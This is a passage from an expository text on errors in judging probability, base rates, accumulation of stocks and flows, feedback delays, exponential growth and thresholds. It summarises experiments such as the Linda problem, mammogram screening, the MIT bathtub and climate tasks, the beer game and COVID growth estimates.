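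Random error could also explain part of the effect. Suppose people judge a chance by recalling cases, and misclassify 10 percent of the cases where the event happened and 10 percent of those where it didn't. They will then judge a 20 percent chance to be 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26 percent. For two such events that cannot both happen, their estimates will add up to 52 percent, but they will put the chance of one or the other happening, which is really 40 percent, at only 42 percent. Such error would sometimes make a feminist bank teller seem more likely than a bank teller, but it should do so in no more than about half of all answers, well short of the 85 percent in the Linda experiment.

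### What a positive test means

New evidence should change a probability, and the size of the change depends on the base rate. Suppose that 1 percent of the women who attend a breast cancer screening have the disease. The test is positive for 80 percent of women with cancer and for 9.6 percent of women without it. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer follows from Bayes' rule, which divides the chance of a true positive by the chance of any positive:

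(0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078.

The chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is less than 8 percent, and most people guess far higher. Many neglect the base rate, which is the small share of the women who have cancer. Many also assume that because 80 percent of women with cancer test positive, 80 percent of women who test positive have cancer. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* describes both errors as prominent even among physicians.

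Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, proposed using natural frequencies, which are counts of cases in one population. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives the screening problem in this form. Of 10,000 women, 100 have breast cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 who don't have it, 950 also test positive. In total, 1,030 women test positive, and 80 of them, or 7.8 percent, have cancer.

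The reader can now ignore the base rate, because the counts 80 and 950 already reflect it. "80 of every 100 women with cancer and 96 of every 1,000 without it" also uses whole numbers, but the reader still needs the base rate because the phrase leaves out how many women are in each group.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) describe a version of this problem in which 8 percent of physicians came close to the right answer when they read probabilities and 46 percent when they read frequencies. Success rates are usually lower. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, combined twenty years of research in a meta-analysis, published in full in 2017. On average, 4 percent of people solved such problems with probabilities and 24 percent with natural frequencies, so about three-quarters still failed with the easier format. Adding a diagram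 raised the figures to 26 and 47 percent.

In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) gave two problems each to 180 students in Regensburg, most of them future mathematics teachers, and asked them to write down their calculations. In about half the problems stated in natural frequencies, the students turned the counts back into probabilities, as German schools had taught them to do. Only 9 percent of those attempts succeeded, compared with 61 percent when students worked with the counts. The students chose their own method, so weaker students might have chosen the worse one. But the strongest group, who got 50 percent of the answers right against 21 percent for the others, used counts no more often.

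The remaining failures have other causes. In a study of 342 college students, *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) found that natural frequencies mainly helped those with high numeracy, meaning skill with numbers, fractions and probabilities. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* cites evidence that performance drops sharply when a problem takes more than one arithmetic step, even if the steps are simple additions.

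Practice helps too. In *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026) gave 256 adults in Britain screening problems stated in natural frequencies. At first, between 32 and 49 percent of answers were right, depending on the group. After six practice problems the next day, that rose to between 54 and 74 percent, and most of the gain remained more than a week later. People who practised without feedback improved about as much as those who also saw animated diagrams and learned whether each answer was correct. The tests before and after practice used the same four problems, which may have inflated the gains, but people did about as well when the researchers reversed the question to ask what a negative result meant.

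### Faults of the mind or of the question

Psychologists have argued since the 1990s over whether such errors are flaws in human reasoning or products of the way researchers state the problem. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that people learned about chances by meeting cases one after another, so they should reason better with counts than with percentages. They compared a mind given percentages to a calculator that works with Arabic numerals but is given Roman ones. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, Gigerenzer rejects the claim that people generally fail at Bayesian reasoning. He cites results from 160 gynaecologists, 21 percent of whom solved a mammogram problem stated in probabilities. After they learned to translate probabilities into natural frequencies, 87 percent did. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the format, because the doctors had also had training.

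Other psychologists accept that natural frequencies help, but think they do so by showing which group lies inside which, and that any wording or picture that makes this clear should work. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) review the evidence in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*. In one experiment, students trained with diagrams did equally well whether the wording used chances or frequencies. In another, advanced medical students who saw the whole structure of a problem in a branching diagram solved 73 percent of the versions with probabilities and 80 percent of those with natural frequencies. When the question was how likely a woman was both to have cancer and to test positive, probabilities often worked better than counts. These results count against the idea that the mind can only handle frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage never claimed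 that, and they replied that groups within groups had been part of their theory from the start, so the two sides now disagree less than their early exchanges suggested.

There was a similar argument about the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman had found in 1983 that people commit the conjunction fallacy less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of people gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked for the number out of 100 men instead, only 25 percent did. *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?* reports that either format can reduce the error if the question names the group the cases come from.

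The psychologist Ralph Hertwig suspected that people also misread "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" means everyone who is either, and if people read "bank tellers and feminists" the same way, they are right to think that group is larger than the group of bank tellers. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tested this in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, with Mellers as arbiter between the other two. They asked students how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to a category, and each student judged only one of the categories. Hertwig predicted that the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" would remove the error, and Kahneman predicted it would not. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*.

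| Experiment | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, with one unrelated category | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| 2001, with no other category | 21 | 30 | 22 |
| 2001, with five other categories | 14 | 26 | 23 |
| 2021, with no other category | 10 | 19 | 20 |

Hertwig's prediction held in only one of the four experiments, and the largest one contradicted it under nearly the same conditions. Misreading "and" therefore explains little of the error with Linda. The error also depends on the story. Chandrashekar and colleagues found no error with a second character, James, a rebellious dropout from an artistic family. People estimated that 18 of 100 men like him were Republicans and that 15 were Republicans and artists, which is consistent with the rule.

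The way problems are presented explains much of people's failure to use base rates correctly, since the same people would do far better with counts and a diagram. But about half still fail when given both, and those who succeed tend to be numerate or to have practised, which suggests that combining chances is a skill most people have not learned. Counts also cannot help with one-off events, which have no past cases to count.

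## Accumulation, delay and feedback

Many hazards build up over time, such as solvent in a reservoir or carbon dioxide in the air. Predicting how the amount will change requires only addition and subtraction, not probability theory, yet students with engineering degrees often get it wrong.

### A bath with the tap running

Suppose 10 litres of water run into an empty bath every minute and 5 litres drain out. The bath holds 5 litres after one minute, 10 after two, 15 after three and 25 after five. The inflow is steady but the level keeps rising. As with the reservoir, it stops rising only when the inflow drops to match the outflow, here 5 litres a minute. If S is the stock, I the inflow and O the outflow, then

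S(next minute) = S(now) + I − O.

For flows that vary continuously, the stock changes at the rate dS/dt = I − O.

Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere follows the same equation. *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that the Global Carbon Project, an international research group, expected human activity to emit 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, up from 42.8 billion the year before. *Las emisiones globales de CO2 alcanzan un nuevo máximo en 2025* (laSexta, 2025) explains that land and oceans remove about half of human emissions, so roughly 22 billion tonnes a year stay in the air. If emissions fell by 30 percent overnight and removal did not change, the air would still gain almost 9 billion tonnes a year. Emissions would have to fall by about half before the concentration stopped rising.

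The bath example is simplified in that its drain runs at the same rate whatever the level. If the outflow grows with the stock, a steady inflow eventually produces a steady level. A tank that gains 10 litres and loses a tenth of its contents each minute levels off at 100 litres. So it is not always a mistake to expect a steady inflow to produce a steady stock. But the natural removal of carbon dioxide has fallen far short of emissions, and warming weakens it. UC Davis' *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025* (2025) reports an estimate that this weakening accounts for 8 percent of the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1960. The extra carbon dioxide causes more warming, which makes this a reinforcing feedback.

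### Tests of graduate students

In tests published in 2000, Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman showed graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a picture of a bathtub, with graphs of the water flowing in and out, and asked them to sketch how the amount of water changed. *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) reports that fewer than half of the students got it right, although the patterns were simple. People made similar mistakes when they had to infer a firm's cash balance from its receipts and spending. Cronin and colleagues use the term "stock-flow failure" for these wrong inferences about a stock from known flows.

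Sterman and Booth Sweeney then devised the climate stabilisation task, which they gave to 212 graduate students at MIT, three-fifths of whom had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The students read a description, taken from an IPCC summary, of how emissions affect the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. They drew how much carbon dioxide they expected land and oceans to remove each year, and then the emissions that would make the concentration level off by 2100. Sterman reports that 84 percent broke the rules of accumulation. Most, 63 percent, drew emissions that levelled off above removal, which would keep the concentration rising.

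Ignorance of the carbon cycle cannot explain these answers, because the students chose the outflow themselves. Whatever outflow they chose, their emissions curve had to equal it by 2100.

Many wrong answers follow the correlation heuristic, the rule that a stock should have the same pattern over time as its inflow. It gives the right answer when the net inflow grows exponentially, because the stock then grows exponentially too. Many economic quantities grow roughly like this, so the rule can work for years. The American federal deficit and national debt rose together between 1950 and 2005, with a correlation of 0.80. But a smaller deficit still adds to the debt, which falls only if the government runs a surplus.

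### Simpler displays, rewards and hints

Cronin and colleagues tried to remove anything from the task that could excuse the error. Their basic task requires no scientific knowledge. A graph shows how many people enter and leave a department store in each of 30 minutes, and participants say when most people entered, when most left, and when the store was fullest and emptiest. The store is fullest at minute 13, where the two curves cross, because more people enter than leave before then and more leave than enter afterwards. It is emptiest at the end, because the area between the curves is twice as large after minute 13 as before it. The researchers asked 12 support staff at MIT which area was larger, and all of them could tell.

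The task's participants were 173 graduate students, mostly from MIT, who had all taken calculus. About 95 percent read the peaks of the two flows correctly, but only 44 percent identified when the store was fullest and 31 percent when it was emptiest. The most common wrong answers, each given by about 30 percent, were the minute when the store was filling fastest and the minute when it was emptying fastest.

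Simplifying the display made little difference. The researchers cut the data to 12 minutes and gave another group of MIT students a line graph, a bar chart, a table or a list of sentences. Between 47 and 69 percent found the minute when the store was fullest, and the differences between formats could have been due to chance. In another experiment, 47 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University read about a store, two cars or a bathtub. The familiar settings did not clearly help, but each version had only 13 to 18 participants, so the experiment could have missed any benefit that was not very large.

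To test whether people were not trying, the researchers told 32 undergraduates at George Mason University that they could leave as soon as they answered everything correctly, and would otherwise stay for an hour. On the first attempt, 16 percent found the fullest minute, compared with 19 percent of students without this incentive. The experimenter marked wrong answers and sent the students back to try again, and many could not believe they were wrong. By the end, 81 percent had found the fullest minute and 84 percent the emptiest. Some may have found the right answers by elimination, since they learned only that an answer was wrong, not why.

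Another experiment used the same numbers as the bath. A store starts empty, and every minute ten people enter and five leave. Participants wrote down how many people were in the store each minute for five minutes. Of 37 undergraduates, 18 got this wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5. A few may have thought the question was about the change in each minute. Still, when participants were given a new graph, about half of those who had written the correct answer, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, found the minute when the store was fullest, and none of the others did.

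Finally, 282 MIT students were each given one of eight pairs of inflows and outflows for a store and drew the number of people inside. Forty-six percent drew a wrong curve, and 71 percent of the wrong curves copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow. Some of the mistakes were fairly mild. In one version the store filled faster and faster, and nearly everyone who failed drew it filling at a constant rate, so they had the direction right. When the inflow fell but stayed above the outflow, only about 15 percent drew the store emptying.

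Serious errors were therefore much rarer here than in the climate task, so no single error rate describes how well people understand accumulation. When the gap between the flows was constant, 17 to 22 percent of the students failed, mostly by drawing a flat line. In the climate task, 63 percent of a similar group made a similar mistake about carbon dioxide. One likely reason for the difference is that people in the climate task start with the stock and have to work out the flows, which is the reverse of this task.

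### The dispute over format

People may understand accumulation but be confused by the way researchers ask about it, much as many people do better with counts than with percentages. In *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, Fischer and Degen gave accumulation problems in different formats and with different cover stories to 277 people aged 18 to 75 with varied educations. About 80 percent solved the problems when they were purely verbal, and the cover story made no difference. Fischer and Degen concluded that format accounts for at least part of people's failure to solve such problems. The abstract, published as *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design*, makes the stronger claim that format largely accounts for it.

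Smaller changes, such as stating the initial stock, also reduced errors substantially. The department store graph doesn't show how many people are inside at the start. People can find the minute when the store is fullest without that number, but its absence may be why 17 percent of the graduate students said that this minute could not be determined, and 25 percent said the same about the emptiest minute.

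Cronin and colleagues had also presented the problem in words, and only 47 percent of the participants who read that version identified the minute when the total was highest. But the text listed 24 numbers, two for each minute, and readers had to do all the subtraction themselves. It was more like a table than an ordinary description of a bath filling up.

Their results do suggest that graphs encourage the correlation heuristic. Among people who wrongly identified the minute when the store was fullest, 44 percent of those given a line graph chose the minute when it was filling fastest, compared with 3 percent of those given a table and 6 percent of those given text. Without a visible peak to mislead them, people given tables or text still did no better overall, because they made other mistakes or said that the answer could not be determined.

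More drastic changes to the graphs seem to work better. In *Does Modification of Representation Format Affect Stock–Flow Thinking?*, people did better with pictures that showed each flow as the amount arriving or leaving per unit of time. According to *Using pictograms improves the understanding of Stock-Flow Systems*, replacing line graphs with pictograms was the only format change that had until then brought a fairly large improvement. In *How we conceptualize climate change*, Funke explains the advantage of words over graphs using force dynamics, a theory that people understand events in terms of forces acting on and resisting each other. A writer can say that emissions push the concentration up while forests and oceans pull it down, but someone reading a graph has to work out that two separate lines oppose each other.

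Whether data are shown as a stock or a flow may also sway people who make no arithmetic mistakes. Spiller et al. (2021), in *Judgments Based on Stocks and Flows*, propose that people judge the same data differently in the two formats. Suppose a country loses 800,000 jobs in one month, 500,000 in the next and 200,000 in the third. A graph of monthly changes rises, which looks like a recovery, while a graph of total jobs falls throughout.

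The format studies make it hard to argue that most adults have no grasp of accumulation. But people may still misjudge it in everyday life, because news reports often give only the inflow. For example, dpa-AFX reported a 0.4 percent fall in fossil fuel emissions for 2026, which sounds like a small step towards cleaner air. Even if total emissions had fallen by that much, they would still have been about twice what land and oceans remove, so the amount in the air would still have risen.

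### Practice in a simulated climate

If people can reason about accumulation when the format suits them, practice might teach them to do it in other formats. *Experience in a Climate Microworld* (Kumar and Dutt, 2018) tested this with a microworld, a simple computer simulation in which people make decisions and see the results. Players set emissions and absorption every five years, watch the level of carbon dioxide in a tank, and try to keep it on a target path until 2100.

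In their first experiment, 100 science and engineering students at an Indian university took a version of the climate stabilisation task on paper. Half had just played two rounds of the simulation, and the other half had played Tetris. Some of the simulation players had practised with carbon dioxide that rose and then levelled off, while others had practised with the same curve presented as blood glucose or room temperature. The table gives the percentage of students who made each error, without and with practice.

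| Practised with | Tested on | Used the correlation heuristic | Broke the rules of accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising carbon dioxide | Rising carbon dioxide | 56 → 28 | 84 → 48 |
| Rising carbon dioxide | Falling carbon dioxide | 76 → 32 | 76 → 40 |
| Glucose and temperature | Temperature | 96 → 24 | 92 → 20 |
| Glucose and temperature | Carbon dioxide | 92 → 44 | 88 → 24 |

The students could apply what they had learned to different problems. Practice with glucose and temperature problems helped them with carbon dioxide problems, and practice with a rising concentration helped them with a falling one. Only the falling concentration required them to draw emissions below absorption.

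It is less clear how deep the learning went. An answer counted as correct if the two curves met when the concentration levelled off and emissions had been correctly above or below absorption until then. A student who had noticed in the simulation that the curves must meet could satisfy most of this criterion without understanding why. The groups also had only 25 students each. On the same problem about rising carbon dioxide, 56 percent of one group without practice used the correlation heuristic, compared with 92 percent of another, a gap as large as some of the apparent benefits of practice.

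The benefit also disappeared in a second experiment, in which 90 students played either one round of the simulation or none. Of those who had played, 83 percent broke the rules of accumulation, compared with 90 percent of those who hadn't. Kumar and Dutt suggest that the simulation overloaded people's working memory, or that one round was too few, but they did not compare one round with two directly.

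In a third experiment, with 60 students, half could use the simulation while they drew their answers. Of these, 43 percent broke the rules, compared with 90 percent of the others. But students who ran it more often did no better than those who ran it once or twice, which would be odd if each run taught them something. The simulation may help only while people can use it, as a calculator does with arithmetic. Kumar and Dutt ask whether people learn about the climate or only how to use the tool to complete the task. They tested people only during or immediately after the simulation, so the experiments don't show whether any learning lasts, which matters for teaching games such as World Climate.

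### Effects that arrive late

The correlation heuristic makes waiting seem safe. If the concentration of carbon dioxide followed emissions, governments could wait until the damage became serious, cut emissions, and see the concentration fall soon afterwards. Sterman points out that waiting works when a problem is quick to notice and quick to fix, as when someone making tea waits for the kettle to whistle before taking it off the heat. But with the climate, there are delays between noticing the harm and adopting a policy, between the policy and lower emissions, and between lower emissions and any effect on concentration and temperature.

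The town's reservoir shows what a delay can cost. Suppose again that 10 kilograms of solvent enter each month and 6 leave, with a two-year delay in the ground. The town waits until the reservoir holds 100 kilograms, the most it considers safe, and makes the factory stop the leak that same day. Solvent already in the ground keeps arriving for 24 months, so the reservoir gains another 96 kilograms. After that it takes 16 months to drain back to 100. The town has acted the moment it saw a problem, and its water is unsafe for more than three years. (Whether people who misjudge stocks also favour waiting is a separate question.)

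Delays can also make people do too much. In the beer distribution game, which MIT has used in teaching since around 1960, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each week they fill the orders they receive and order more beer from the next player up the chain. They pay for every case they store and twice as much for every case they owe a customer. Beer takes several weeks to arrive. Customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that.

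Sterman analysed 11 of these games, with 44 players, in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989). Weekly customer demand rose only once, by 4 cases, but weekly orders to the brewery typically climbed from 4 cases to more than 30 and then collapsed. The teams' costs averaged about 2,000 dollars, ten times what they would have been under a simple, sensible ordering rule. Afterwards, many players blamed customers, believing that demand had fluctuated wildly.

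Sterman's explanation is that players forgot about beer they had already ordered. Suppose a shop is 8 cases short and deliveries take four weeks. If the owner orders 8 extra cases every week until the shortage ends, she will order 32 before the first 8 arrive and end up with 24 too many. Her orders form a balancing loop, because a shortage leads to orders that remove it, but the delay makes the loop overshoot. Sterman estimated that players gave beer on order only about a third of the weight they gave beer in stock.

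Players could have had a better reason for ordering too much, because they didn't know what customers would buy or how the other players would behave. Croson, Donohue and colleagues tested this in *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2014). Orders still swung when everyone knew that customer demand would never change, but they swung less when players no longer had to guess what their partners would do. So players overordered partly to protect themselves against other people's mistakes, but they also seem to have neglected delays.

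The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner saw similar overcorrection in people working alone. In an experiment he describes in *The Logic of Failure*, people used a dial to control the temperature of a simulated cold store that responded slowly. Many turned the dial again before their last change had taken effect, made the store too cold, and then overcorrected in the other direction.

Dörner and his colleagues also had 48 people each govern Lohhausen, a simulated town of a few thousand inhabitants, for ten simulated years. Those who did badly tended to jump between problems and to react to current conditions rather than trends. When a measure had no immediate effect, they often increased it, and later had to reverse it. Intelligence test scores did not predict who would govern well, though later researchers doubted that the simulation measured performance reliably enough to reveal a link.

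Lohhausen had around 2,000 linked variables, and its mayors knew few of the connections, so their failures may reflect missing information as much as poor reasoning. The department store task has only one stock and two flows, all visible to participants, so mistakes on it are much better evidence of poor reasoning. Dörner's participants also governed Tanaland, an imaginary region of Africa, where the main problem was easier to foresee. A typical participant improved medical care and the food supply, and life got better for some years. But the food supply grew by roughly constant amounts while the population grew by a constant percentage, and the improvements ended in famine.

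## Exponential growth and thresholds

People fail to foresee a famine like Tanaland's partly because exponential growth looks almost like a straight line at first. Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate such growth exponential growth bias.

### Interest on interest

A quantity that starts at V₀ and grows at a rate r in each period reaches, after t periods,

V = V₀(1 + r)ᵗ.

An amount of 1 that grows by 50 percent per period becomes 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325, after 20 periods. Someone who instead adds half of the original amount each period gets 1 + 20 × 0.5 = 11. The gap comes entirely from growth on earlier growth, which is small at first, so after two periods the correct answer is 2.25 and the linear answer is 2.

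Most people's answers lie somewhere between these extremes. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, describe the range with one parameter, α, which is 0 for someone who sees growth as linear and 1 for someone who sees it correctly. With a constant growth rate, their formula for the perceived value is

V₀[(1 + αr)ᵗ + (1 − α)rt].

The model treats a person as if they put a share α of the interest into an account that compounds and the rest under a mattress. With α at one half, the example gives 1.25²⁰ + 0.5 × 0.5 × 20, or about 92. A person halfway to the correct view of growth therefore gives an answer that is less than 3 percent of the correct one. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) restates the model as a weighted average of the linear and the correct answers, which would give 1,668 for the same α. So a figure for the strength of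 someone's bias means little without the formula used to calculate it.

Levy and Tasoff estimated α for a representative sample of the US population. Participants answered ten questions about the value of financial assets, earned money for accuracy, and could use a calculator or ask a friend. About a third had an α of 0, and 96 percent were below 1. Someone with the median α of 0.6 would answer about 194 in the example instead of 3,325. Older and better educated people did no better, and a graph meant to correct the bias had no effect. Some errors were more basic. When the questions involved regular payments into an account, a third of the answers were lower than the sum of the payments without interest.

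The length of a period matters too, because the formula predicts no error over a single period and larger errors when the same stretch of time contains more of them. Suppose a lender charges 15 percent a fortnight and adds unpaid interest to the debt. A debt of 100 dollars grows to about 3,786 dollars in a year, but a borrower who ignores compounding expects 490. If the lender quoted the yearly rate of 3,686 percent, the borrower would have nothing left to compound. (Some American payday loans do charge more than 3,000 percent a year.)

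The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman brought the bias into the study of household finance in 2009, using American surveys from 1977 and 1983 that included a question about interest rates. According to Levy and Tasoff's summary, people who made larger errors on that question had more short-term debt relative to income, saved less, held less of their wealth in shares and were poorer overall. Their long-term debt was no different, which also fitted Stango and Zinman's model. They later found that when the authorities enforced a law requiring lenders to disclose yearly rates, the gap between the rates paid by the most and least biased borrowers narrowed. This suggests that lenders had been charging biased customers more.

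A single survey question with no reward for a correct answer is a weak measure, but Levy and Tasoff found a similar result with a better one. People who perceived exponential growth correctly (α = 1) had 55 to 90 percent more savings than people who perceived it as linear (α = 0), after adjusting for income, education, age and other differences. But people with savings also have more reason to learn how interest works, so part of the link may come from wealth improving understanding.

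### The founding experiments and their critics

Wagenaar and Sagaria's 1975 experiments, the first published on the subject, used a made-up pollution index. The index rose by a factor of about 2.7 a year from 1970 to 1974, and participants had to predict its value for 1979. At the same growth rate it would reach about 22,000, but 90 percent of participants predicted less than half of that.

Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted the answers with a formula in which people take the growth to be exponential but use too small an exponent. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that people typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent. For 50 percent growth over 20 periods, that means counting no more than 4 periods, which gives an answer of about 5, even lower than the linear 11. Levy and Tasoff point out that the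 formula implies people go wrong in the first period, before anything has compounded, but three-quarters of their own participants got that period exactly right.

The 90 percent figure is also less damning than it sounds, because small differences in the growth factor multiply over the five years between the last data point and the prediction. Someone who took the factor to be 2.3 instead of 2.7, and then multiplied correctly, would reach only about 43 percent of the target and count among the failures, despite having understood that the growth was exponential. Nearly five decades after the experiments, Hamann (2022) called the study "seriously flawed" in *On getting it right by being wrong*. Hamann presents it as a case in which experienced researchers underestimated exponential dynamics themselves, and others cited their work for decades without checking it.

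Researchers also disagreed early on about how people arrived at their low answers. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argued that they were fitting a polynomial curve rather than misjudging an exponential one. The series 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8, 16 and 32 if each number is double the last, or with 7, 11 and 16 if the steps between the numbers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both continuations speed up, and the first three numbers fit either one. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, defended the older account but agreed that people underestimate the growth and that the mental process was unclear.

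Later experiments stated the growth rate, so the objection about ambiguous series does not apply to them, and people still answered far too low. The evidence for the bias therefore does not depend on the 1975 study, though that study probably should not be used to estimate the bias's size.

In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found that people made considerably smaller errors when exponential growth was presented as a falling series. Crowding, for example, can be given as people per square kilometre, which rises, or as square metres per person, which falls. When people saw the falling series as numbers instead of a graph, about a quarter of them met the mathematical standard. Wagenaar and Timmers also found that showing more data points did not help.

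### Counting infections

In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to guess the number of coronavirus cases in their country on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The guesses rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7 percent on average. Conservatives understated it more than liberals did, but their guesses for the first three days were higher than those of liberals, so they had not simply taken the epidemic less seriously.

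This part of the research concerned the past, so it tested memory as well as reasoning. People who couldn't remember Tuesday's figure may have estimated it by working backwards from a recent one in equal steps. The next two experiments give better evidence of whether the error affects what people want done.

In one study, half the participants first read a short warning that many people wrongly think cases increase at a steady pace, when the number was actually doubling every three days. Their guesses of case numbers curved upwards more than the other half's, and they supported social distancing more. But only they were told the doubling time, so they may have become more supportive because they learned how fast the virus was spreading, rather than because they understood exponential growth.

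The last experiment avoids this problem. All participants read the current number of cases and the doubling time of three days, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. If the doubling continued, the number would be 32 times as high by then. Half of them first made predictions for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. Their final predictions were 173 percent higher than those of participants who predicted only day 15, and they were more in favour of distancing and a lockdown. Since both groups had the same facts, the difference must come from working through the steps. The evidence is limited, though, because the increase in support was only narrowly statistically significant in both experiments (p = 0.019 and p = 0.024), and Lammers and colleagues measured it within minutes of the exercise.

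On 25 and 26 March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 227 students to imagine a country with 974 infections and answer questions intuitively, without a calculator. Nearly all the students were at Swiss universities, and none studied science or engineering. Half read daily growth rates, while the others read the equivalent doubling times. Everyone estimated how many infections there would be after 30 days of slow growth and after 30 days of fast growth, and how many the country would avoid by slowing growth from the fast rate to the slow one.

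| Question | Correct answer | Median answer with growth rates | Median answer with doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth: 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | 13,000 | 5,000 (65% of people too low) | 15,000 (41% too low) |
| Fast growth: 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | 1,000,000 | 15,000 (90% too low) | 256,000 (67% too low) |
| Infections avoided by slowing growth | 985,000 | 8,600 (94% too low) | 82,000 (87% too low) |

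Doubling times probably help because they make the arithmetic easier. Something that grows by 26% a day doubles about every three days, so in thirty days it doubles ten times, which multiplies it by 1,024. Many people can work that out roughly in their heads, but few can raise 1.26 to the thirtieth power. This suggests that part of what psychologists measure as a misconception is difficulty with arithmetic. People don't seem to know whether the misconception or the arithmetic is holding them back. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, found that how much people would pay for help with the arithmetic had little to do with how much it would improve their answers.

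Schonger and Sele recommend the rule of 72, which estimates doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. Growth of 9 percent a day gives a doubling time of 8 days. Growth of 26 percent a day gives 2.8 days, which is slightly too short.

The medians also suggest that no single value of α describes a person. In Levy and Tasoff's formula, the 5,000 for slow growth corresponds to an α of about 0.5 and the same group's 15,000 for fast growth to about 0.3, so the bias was stronger when growth was faster.

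People did worst on the question about avoided infections, which is the closest of the three to a policy decision. The correct answer is the difference between the answers to the other two questions, yet most participants gave a figure lower than the difference between their own two answers. This happened mostly when the question came first, as it would in public debate. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, an earlier article on the same experiment, describes a version that asked about time instead. The slower growth delays the millionth case by about 50 days, and the median participant judged this delay correctly.

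Knowing about the bias did not prevent it. Between 83 and 91 percent of the students, depending on the group, thought that most other participants had answered too low.

Graphs can mislead in the same way. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extended epidemic curves and fell well short of the true values, especially when the graph was an ordinary one and the epidemic was already well advanced. With a logarithmic graph, some of their predictions came close to the true values. On such a graph, each step up the axis multiplies the number by the same factor, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. People are good at extending straight lines, as Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) confirmed with 521 participants in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*. Readers still have to know that a gentle slope on a logarithmic graph can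 represent very rapid growth.

### Where growth ends

If the 974 infections went on growing by 26 percent a day, they would outnumber the people on Earth by day 69. Real growth runs out of something first: people to infect, light for the algae, customers for a new product. Biologists often describe it with the logistic equation,

dV/dt = rV(1 − V/K),

where K is the most that the surroundings can support. While V is 1 percent of K, growth runs at 99 percent of its full rate, and the curve is nearly impossible to tell from an exponential one. At half of K the rate has dropped by half. Early data therefore reveal r fairly well and K hardly at all, and someone who extends the early curve with perfect arithmetic can end up further from the truth than someone who draws a straight line.

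Low answers might then reflect experience. People have seen many things grow, and nearly all of them slowed down, so they could reasonably expect the next one to slow down too. This may well explain some of the underestimation in experiments that show people a series of numbers and ask what comes next. It can't explain why, in the Swiss experiment, people given growth rates answered so differently from people given doubling times. Both groups were asked about the same epidemic and had the same reasons to expect a slowdown, yet one group's median answer was 17 times the other's.

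Whether an answer is an error also depends on the question. "What does 974 become after 30 days of 26 percent daily growth?" has one correct answer, but the answer to "How many people will be infected in a month?" depends on what governments and frightened citizens do. A low forecast may turn out right because other people took a high one seriously. The same difficulty arises in studies of public forecasts of AI progress, such as Meikle and Bonner's.

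The opposite mistake is to think that only fast growth is exponential. Schonger and Sele consider this belief dangerous because an epidemic with few cases adds few new ones each day, so people may not recognise the growth as exponential until the epidemic is well under way.

### Change without warning

Exponential growth shows up in the figures before it becomes overwhelming, but the figures people watch may show no sign of an approaching threshold. Suppose the oxygen in a lake starts at 8 milligrams per litre and falls by half a milligram each year, and the fish can survive at any level down to 3. For ten years the anglers catch as many fish as ever, and from their accurate records they could wrongly conclude that the lake is healthy. In the eleventh year the oxygen falls below 3 milligrams and the fish die.

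More experience of the same kind would not have helped the anglers, because they could not tell from catches above the threshold what would happen below it. They needed to measure oxygen and to learn the limit from another source, such as a laboratory or another lake. It is hard to blame them for a reasoning error if nobody had told them the oxygen level or the limit. They also cannot learn by trial and error, because phosphorus now comes from the mud, and cutting fertiliser back to the level of the tenth year may not restore the oxygen, let alone the fish.

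Scientists can sometimes detect a threshold before a system reaches it. A lake close to tipping often takes longer to recover from a small disturbance, such as a storm that stirs up the mud. A visitor wouldn't notice this slower recovery, but frequent measurements can reveal it. Some abrupt changes happen without this warning sign.

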